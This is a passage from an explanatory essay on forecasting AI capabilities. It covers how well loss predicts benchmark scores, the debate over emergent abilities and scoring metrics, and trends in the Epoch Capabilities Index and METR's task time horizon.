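The 39% figure probably understates how well the two-step method works. A task counted as "clean" only if its scores formed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task with a steep S-shaped rise counted as irregular. A logistic curve could describe such a task, although a forecaster who had seen only its flat beginning could not have predicted the rise. Some tasks also appear to have no trend because the models being compared are too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no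 trend in one collection of models but a visible one in another with a wider range of losses. Still, the 46 tasks came from well-known benchmarks, and irregular results were common among them.

Their other findings are harder to explain away. They used a test of conversational question answering to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code. This makes it harder to infer general abilities from the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, because each company measured loss on its own code. Details of the test matter too. A benchmark of common-sense questions gave a clean curve in one research group's experiments and an irregular one in another's, where the questions had fewer answer options.

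Loss and benchmark scores are more consistently related when models are trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such models have equal abilities if their losses are equal, even if they differ in size and design. But this doesn't make the abilities predictable. A forecaster who has seen only models with losses above 2.10 still won't know what models with a loss of 1.95 will score, even if they all score alike.

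### The probability of the wrong answers

Benchmark scores are hard to predict partly because of how multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into marks. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the steps for five families of models on twelve benchmarks. The model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. Suppose the correct option gets 40%. If the other three get 20% each, the model is right, but if one of them gets 45%, it is wrong. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, because loss depends only on the probability of the correct text.

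The team then checked how closely results on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they expressed that probability as a share of the probability given to all the listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

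Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a thousand questions, because a shift of probability between two wrong options changes the mark only if one of them was competing with the right one. This shows that the average score can't be derived from loss alone, but it could still follow a smooth curve if the wrong options gained probability in some regular way as models grew. The researchers did find that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together, but for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

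Wrong answer options also can't be the whole explanation. Krajewski and colleagues' direct formula had its largest error on GSM8K, which requires the model to produce a number rather than choose from a list.

### Predicting across developers

The forecasts described so far use a series of models built with one recipe. Outside forecasters usually have to combine models from many developers, who get different amounts of ability from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) report in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that Owen (2024) fitted S-curves of score against compute to such a mixed collection. They propose replacing compute with a measure of ability based on the models' scores on common benchmarks.

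Researchers collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Three combined scores accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. Within each family, the first combined score rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The researchers then used a logistic curve to predict performance on another, harder task from the three combined scores.

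To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. They used four tasks on which earlier researchers had said models improve suddenly, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Predictions from the combined scores were much more accurate than predictions from compute. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the cutoff for "weaker" models to a quarter of the usual compute, because too many models below the usual cutoff were already nearly perfect. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the most capable models available for download. The curves predicted the newer models' results well.

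This is one of the better tests because the curves were published before the new models were released. But the method needs a model's scores on several benchmarks to predict its score on another, so it works only for models that already exist. To forecast a future model's score, someone would first have to predict its combined benchmark scores from compute, within a single developer's family of models.

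### Averages and short extrapolations

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. Gadre and colleagues, whose results on 46 individual tasks looked disorderly, reported clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks, as Schaeffer and colleagues note. This is partly because unrelated errors tend to cancel. If a forecaster misses each of 46 tasks by about 20 points, in random and unrelated directions, the average will be off by only about 3 points. Errors with a common cause do not cancel in this way. If the predicted loss is too low, for example, the predicted scores will tend to be too high on all the tasks.

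The evidence therefore supports only a fairly narrow version of the rule. A forecaster can predict a model's average score over many tasks if the model is built much like its predecessors and uses less than about ten times their compute. Scores on single tasks can also be predicted over that range if the smaller models already do well above guessing, though some forecasts will be off by five points or more. A forecast for a single task over a large step in compute is unreliable. OpenAI's coding forecast succeeded over a large step, but only for an averaged logarithm on problems that the small models could already sometimes solve.

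### Reasoning models

Most of these tests used models straight from pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied models after all their later training. It covered about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, including reasoning models such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, and found that this score follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

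They then fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. Averaged over all six, the error in this share was 2.2 points, modestly better than the 3.6 points for a baseline that ignored compute. The check covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so it shows that the curve was stable over time but doesn't show that it can predict the scores of larger models.

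Mathematics was the clearest exception. On the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that had only been pretrained already came close to the best later scores on MMLU-Pro but fell far below them in mathematics. Mathematics scores therefore depend much more than MMLU-Pro scores do on what developers do after pretraining, which neither pretraining compute nor loss measures.

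OpenAI's figures show the same gap. Pachocki's post matches levels of loss to abilities. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but this forecast is hard to score because it names no benchmark. Pachocki also acknowledges that writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower a model's loss. A loss-to-score curve fitted to earlier models would therefore have predicted the same scores for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, whose losses are equal.

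A forecaster could try to add a curve for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve to the share of problems a model solves as this training continues:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and B sets the steepness. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain. The fit leaves out roughly the first 1,500 hours of processor time, when training is unstable. It also uses problems of the same kind as those in training, so it doesn't directly predict the score on an unfamiliar benchmark.

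*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this formula with a simpler one, in which the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fit the observed runs almost perfectly, although only the first has a ceiling. Extrapolation was reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics and average scores, and less so for coding and planning. As in pretraining, averages were easier to predict than some single skills, but the extrapolations covered a much smaller increase in compute.

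Scores also depend on how much compute a model uses to answer. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 models and finds that accuracy rises with this compute and then levels off, early on GSM8K and much later on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. A forecast for a reasoning model therefore has to specify how the model will be run. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that evaluations should specify how a model was run, because "more compute when answering" can refer to several different procedures.

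The effects of heavier reinforcement learning, more compute for answering and written-out reasoning are hard to separate using past scores because, as Epoch AI points out, all three arrived within the same few months. To measure what each contributes, researchers would have to vary it while holding the others fixed.

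## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

By 2022 researchers had found dozens of cases like GPT-3's three-digit addition, in which small models scored near zero and a larger one did well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected these cases and gave the rule about sudden abilities its standard form. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As compute increases, scores stay at chance level up to some critical scale and then rise well above chance. The paper concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

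One example is a set of arithmetic problems with two-digit and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then their scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but the rise came at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the reason and suggested training one that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the old design and about eight times GPT-3's compute, so the design was not the obstacle.

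The definition doesn't require a jump, since an ability that was absent at one model size and grew slowly over the next three would qualify. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo separated the claim that abilities appear sharply from the claim that they appear at sizes nobody can foresee. A forecaster can cope with a steep rise at a size known in advance more easily than with a gentle rise that begins without warning.

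Wei and colleagues also warn that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size did not, possibly because its training data was better.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use "emergent" more loosely, for any ability that nobody explicitly trained, however gradually it arrived. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to memory, linguistic knowledge and the use of examples in the prompt. Their claim is about what the abilities consist of and doesn't address whether they arrive suddenly.

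### The metric objection

Schaeffer, who later led the study of how wrong options disturb multiple-choice scores, argued with Miranda and Koyejo that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p that a model gets a token right then rises smoothly too. If an answer has L tokens, only a wholly right answer counts, and errors are independent of each other, the expected score is p^L. For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

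| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 82% |

The score jumps even though nothing in the model changes suddenly. The largest improvement in per-token accuracy, from 0.50 to 0.80, adds 11 points to the score, while the much smaller one from 0.90 to 0.98 adds 47. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would most likely score zero.

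Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not really independent. A model that gets all ten tokens right on half the questions and none right on the other half also has a token accuracy of 0.50, but it scores 50%. The formula therefore shows how scoring could produce a jump, but one still has to check whether it did.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested three predictions of the idea that scoring causes the apparent jumps, using GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The first was that a metric with partial credit would show steady progress on the same answers. Measured by the number of edits needed to correct each answer, the models did improve smoothly. The second was that a larger test would show the small models scoring slightly above zero, and it did. The third was that longer answers would lower the exact-match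 score geometrically, because each extra token multiplies it by the probability of getting a token right, while the number of edits would grow roughly in proportion to length. Both patterns held approximately. Still, four sizes are few for a claim of smoothness. The two largest models had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the test could not show whether performance jumped somewhere in that 26-fold gap.

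The team next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics ever showed a possible jump. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under just two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, which marks each answer either right or wrong.

The 92% is less decisive than it sounds, because it depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. The remaining 8% are only the cases that appeared under some other metric, which may also distort the results, though *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes them as abilities that remain emergent.

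When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's public outputs using the Brier score (the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answers) instead of the multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared. They also pointed out that about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families make nearly 90,000 combinations, some of which will appear to show a jump by chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues last tested vision models. They knew of no reports of sudden abilities in these models, so they set out to create some. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the count rose sharply at a certain size. Networks that classified handwritten characters also seemed to jump when they earned a point only for getting several characters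 in a row right. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump. The evidence on whether metrics produced the jumps in language models comes from the arithmetic and BIG-Bench results, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not ruling out real emergence.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores were flat. They considered this an incomplete explanation because some jumps occur on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer right.

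For such tasks, the objection has to use a threshold instead of p^L. In the simplest version, from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an underlying skill rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, and the score on a question flips from 0 to 1 once the skill passes a certain level. But a benchmark averages many questions, so its score jumps only if many of them flip at about the same size, and the metric alone doesn't explain why they would.

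### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss instead of model size. On eight benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval), models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Small models trained for a long time followed the same curve as large ones trained briefly. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower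 loss have.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, as the metric objection predicts, but they showed that it can improve without the model getting better at identifying the right answer. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that puts 70% on a random option and 10% on each of the others has an expected score of 1.02. The second model could improve to 0.75 just by giving every option equal probability. A smoothly improving Brier score, such as LaMDA's, is therefore evidence of learning only where it is better than the score for uniform guessing.

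However, Du and colleagues found that scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2. Their result supports the claim that abilities arrive without warning in the benchmark scores, but not the claim that they arrive all at once. The evidence is also limited. Two of the four benchmarks contain the same problems in different languages, and the check with continuous metrics covered only the two multiple-choice exams. On GSM8K, the flat stretch could still be a result of scoring answers by exact match on the final number. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their text and tokenizer.

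*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that a threshold remained on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a common-sense test, under a metric based on probabilities. The ability that appears on MMLU may be modest. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that scores jump when a model learns the multiple-choice format, which would mean that the model already had some of the knowledge. Du and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved steadily from the beginning. They suspect that the difficulty of the questions matters more than the format.

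### Training runs that differ only by chance

Studies of scaling usually plot a single training run at each size, so readers can't tell an effect of size from luck. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that did well and another that failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped.

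Suppose that 10% of training runs succeed at one model size, 50% at the next and 90% at the largest, and that a success scores 100 and a failure 0. The average score rises from 10 to 50 to 90, although every individual model scores either 0 or 100. Someone who trains one model per size will probably see 0 at the smallest size and 100 at the largest, and will report a jump. The jump is real, and averaging hides it, but the size at which it occurs depends partly on the random seed.

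The split persisted when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also found a minimum size. For example, no run succeeded with fewer than three layers, but some succeeded with exactly three. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above the minimum, so the size at which one particular model acquires an ability can be much larger than the ability requires.

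Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so for MMLU the team took Qwen2.5, a family of downloadable models, reset the last layer to random values 80 times, and retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, some copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near 0% and others scored 25% or more, while copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around 25% or better. The split also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, though the ordinary training loss varied smoothly. The copies near 0% had failed to produce valid answers, so the groups differed mostly in answer format. Resetting a layer is also only a rough substitute for an independent training run.

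A newer experiment avoids that substitute. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia, a public family of models with saved copies from throughout training. It covered ten runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models did at each size from 160 million parameters up. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between consecutive saved copies, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. This probability is a continuous metric, so the metric objection does not apply.

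Baherwani and colleagues also looked for the cause of the jump. A model has many attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on to predict the next one. At the jump, a few heads switched from drawing nearly equally on all earlier tokens to a specific pattern, such as drawing on the previous token. When the researchers transplanted the new patterns of 16 heads into the copy of the model saved just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability.

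Each of their tests was a single prompt, and different prompts for the same task switched at slightly different times. The score on a benchmark with hundreds of prompts would therefore change more gradually, as the overall loss does. Other abrupt changes can reverse. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports behaviours that switch back and forth during pretraining, even when measured by the gap in probability between right and wrong answers. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable over the same period.

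So real jumps do exist, at least for narrow skills in small models. Nobody has repeated these experiments with many seeds on a model the size of GPT-3, let alone a current frontier model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, and that researchers still can't generally tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

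### When only the whole answer is useful

A jump can matter even when the metric fully explains it. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. For someone who needs all ten tokens right, the model with 98% token accuracy is useful and the one with 80% mostly is not. Snell and colleagues make this point in response to the metric objection, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on what people want.

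The objection still helps forecasters, since a metric with partial credit may show progress while the useful score is flat. But they then need a way to convert partial credit back into the useful score. For short answers, p^L is a reasonable start. No comparable formula exists for a long program that can be right in many ways.

### Looking for a threshold in advance

One way around this problem is to keep the all-or-nothing metric but measure success rates much more finely. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model answer the same question up to 100,000 times and stopped when it had produced one or two right answers. If the first right answer comes on the 20,000th attempt, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000. Small models that score zero on ordinary tests had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rates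 rose steadily with model size.

Hu and colleagues fitted the rates with the formula P = exp(−c/N^α), where P is the success rate, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants for the task. This is the same kind of curve as Krajewski and colleagues' direct formula, with model size in place of compute. In an invented example, a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and −log P halves with each tenfold increase in size. The success rate then rises from 0.01% to 1% at 1 billion parameters, 10% at 10 billion and 32% at 100 billion. Given one attempt at each of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, although it lies on the same smooth curve as the others.

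The team used the results of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict those of one with 2.4 billion. They predicted a success rate of 5.987% on the HumanEval programming problems, and the actual rate was 5.990%. They emphasize this prediction, which was the most accurate of four. For a second series of models, the predictions were off by about 3% of the true value on HumanEval, 2% on a task about dates, and 19% on a task of naming a film from a string of emoji. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest.

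Another eight tasks require a model to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five of them, performance improved faster than the formula predicts. On the other three, the smallest models failed even in 100,000 attempts, so the researchers could not classify the curve. A forecaster who had found a tiny success rate on one of the five tasks and extended the formula would have predicted too little progress. Hu and colleagues considered whether the acceleration arose because the tasks need several reasoning steps, but proved that, under their formula, this would slow improvement, because the hardest step eventually limits success on the whole task. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for a task and that a better one takes over as the model grows. This fits the curves, but they did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

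Repeated sampling doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where even a model that knows nothing soon hits the right option. Snell and colleagues' method does. They fine-tuned small models, which means training them briefly on examples of the task itself, and found that fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. More training examples move the threshold further. The researchers described this movement by

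E(D) = k (log D)^a + C

where E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of examples, and k, a and C are constants to fit. Extending the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared the prediction with models of 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold, which was their criterion for success. That criterion is generous because, in the corrected scaling formula, going from 10²² to 10²³ operations lowers loss by only 0.109, so a forecast could pass while being wrong by almost a factor of ten in compute. But many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1. By the same criterion, the method gave a warning at about a quarter of the necessary compute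 on MMLU and GSM8K, and at about half on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammar.

All four thresholds were known beforehand, so this was a backtest. Snell and colleagues also made one forecast beyond the models they had. It was for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which every Llama 2 model scored below 0.2%. They estimated that a Llama 2 model would begin to solve these problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion, so they could not check the forecast.

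Other researchers look for warning signs inside the model while it trains. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found that in all 54 combinations of hard task, model size and random seed, a measure of how the model arranges its internal representations changed before the model learned the task. This result alone is not enough for a forecast, because the same change might also occur in models that never learn the task.

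In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether a warning sign inside a model can predict when an ability will appear. He trained small models to copy repeated sequences. His warning sign was an attention head that attends to the previous token, a known component of the copying mechanism. It appeared about 15% of a training run before the ability did. With all constants fixed in advance, his forecast intervals contained the true time in 19 of 20 new runs. He then built an artificial language in which such a head is useful for other reasons, and trained ten models on it that could not learn to copy. The sign gave a false alarm in all ten. Combining it with a measure of the model's behaviour removed the false alarms, but finding such a combination requires understanding how the ability works. The method predicts when an ability will appear within one training run, not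 which size of model will have it.

### What a score near zero can mean

When a model scores zero, a forecaster should first check how low a success rate the test could have detected. If a model gets none of 100 questions right, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If answers are ten tokens long and errors are independent, a model with a 3% success rate gets about 70% of tokens right. A model that scores zero could therefore know nothing, or it could get most of a typical answer right.

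Chance-level scores on multiple-choice tests are equally ambiguous. In *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026), 435 small models all scored 24.2% on 2,000 MMLU questions, give or take five questions, even though they gave different probabilities on every question. The score reflected only which answer letter the models favoured. The differences in probability need not reflect knowledge either, as the Brier example shows.

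The next step is to look for progress below the threshold by giving partial credit, sampling many answers or fine-tuning on the task. If the results improve from one model size to the next, a forecaster can extrapolate them, but the successful forecasts described here extended to only about two to four times the compute of the models they were based on. The estimate should also allow for faster growth than the fitted curve, because performance grew faster than the curve on five of Hu and colleagues' eight tasks.

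If none of these checks shows progress, a score of zero is weak evidence about the next model. Word in Context looked hopeless until PaLM, but on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks even the largest PaLM model did no better than chance. A reasonable forecast gives substantial probability both to success in the next model and to failure in several more. It should also allow for the ability appearing without an increase in size. Training with a different random seed may succeed where one run failed, and a PaLM model smaller than GPT-3 succeeded at tasks GPT-3 could not do, possibly because of better data or design.

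## Does AI progress follow a straight line over time?

Models from different years are harder to compare than models of different sizes, which one developer can build at the same time and give the same test. No single benchmark suits models from every year, so plotting progress by date requires a scale that covers a wider range of ability. Forecasters mostly use two such scales, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, and whether progress looks straight depends partly on how these scales work.

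### The capability index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain the method behind the index. It treats a model's ability as a single number, like a chess player's rating, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. In its simplest form, the expected score is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which determines how quickly scores climb from floor to ceiling. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Statisticians call this kind of formula an item-response model.

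As a hypothetical example, two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2, but one has a difficulty of 130 and the other 150. On the ECI's scale, 130 is the ability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 is the ability of GPT-5 (2025).

| Model's ability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
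| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

If we had only the easier benchmark, progress would seem to nearly stop after 140, whereas it would seem to begin there if we had only the harder one. The formula can join the two because the model at 140 has an informative score on both, which makes it possible to estimate how much harder one is than the other. Ho and colleagues joined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models this way. They did not need to run new tests, and they could compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

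Under the formula, with a slope of 0.2, a gain of ten points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 7.4, wherever the model starts. So if the index rises in a straight line, the odds on any given benchmark grow by a constant factor each year, though the yearly gains aren't necessarily equally useful.

Reducing ability to one number is a strong simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Training a model heavily for the kinds of task in the index will raise its score even if the model gets no better at anything else.

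### The time horizon

METR's scale, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), uses hours instead of points. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks that a program can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times for each task. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR has no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks, so it uses an expert's estimate for those.

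Each model then attempts every task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. α reflects the model's ability, and β determines how much each doubling of task length lowers p. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7, the curve gives a 67% chance of success on one-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 30 minutes.

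This is the same item-response formula, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. If difficulty rises linearly with that logarithm, a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, which appears as a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models usually finish much sooner than people do. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon at the time was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

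### Eight curves on four scales

Epoch AI's April 2026 backtest applied its eight candidate curves to both of these scales and to two narrower ones, one built from mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For METR's data, it used the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line meant exponential growth in hours.

On three of the four scales (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index), the best forecasts six months ahead came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, rather than a single line for all models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

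More frequent releases could have made progress seem to accelerate when it hadn't, because the record for best model gets more chances to rise. To account for this, Epoch AI drew a line between successive record holders in one version of the data and scored the curves on every day in between, and the main conclusions still held.

However, Epoch AI could not determine the shape of the acceleration. On each of the three scales, several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well as the pair of lines. The choice of curve hardly matters for a six-month forecast, but it does for a two-year one. Suppose an index rose by 8 points one year and 15 the next. If it keeps rising by 15 points a year, it will gain 30 points over the next two years. If the yearly gain keeps growing by 7 points, it will gain 51.

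On WeirdML, one straight line through all the models gave the best forecasts. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not trained models for the benchmark's setting, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a break in the trend.

The difference matters because the three accelerating scales consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up. METR has since added tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This only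 partly supports the warning, because it shows that models are worse at judgment, not that they are improving at it more slowly.

### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted that record much better than a hyperbola or a straight line in hours. By August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far.

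METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, revised the task collection and estimated the growth again. The doubling times came out as follows:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row is the same in both columns partly because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and reused their old estimates. The doubling time shrinks as the starting date moves forward, whichever tasks METR uses. If growth had followed a single exponential, the doubling time would be the same in every row, apart from noise. Doubling every 196 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, and doubling every 89 days means 17-fold.

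Changing the tasks also made the line steeper. With the new collection, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, which are early points on the line, fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5, a late point, rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in kind from the old ones. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so the human times for the tasks that matter most for the newest models were mostly estimates.

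When Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* in November 2026, METR's doubling time was about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. This is somewhat longer than 89 days, but METR had changed the tasks again and added much longer ones, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown.

Part of the speed-up on METR's chart could come from the scale, where Nguyen and Fithian found an easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Models crossed that stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes on the new tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in early 2025 and had a horizon of 60 minutes. Some of the fast growth measured from 2023 or 2024 is therefore suspect.

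The growth after that stretch is harder to dismiss. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of around 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Going from one hour to 12 in a year means doubling roughly every three months. Even at the bottom of the interval, the horizon doubled about every five months. The ECI, which isn't based on how long tasks take humans, also shows an acceleration.

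Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, had used the trend to forecast the longest horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run doubling time implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra set a median forecast of 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within two months of the forecast. This was still consistent with exponential growth, but the slope from 2019 to 2025 was too low.

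### What errors in the human times can change

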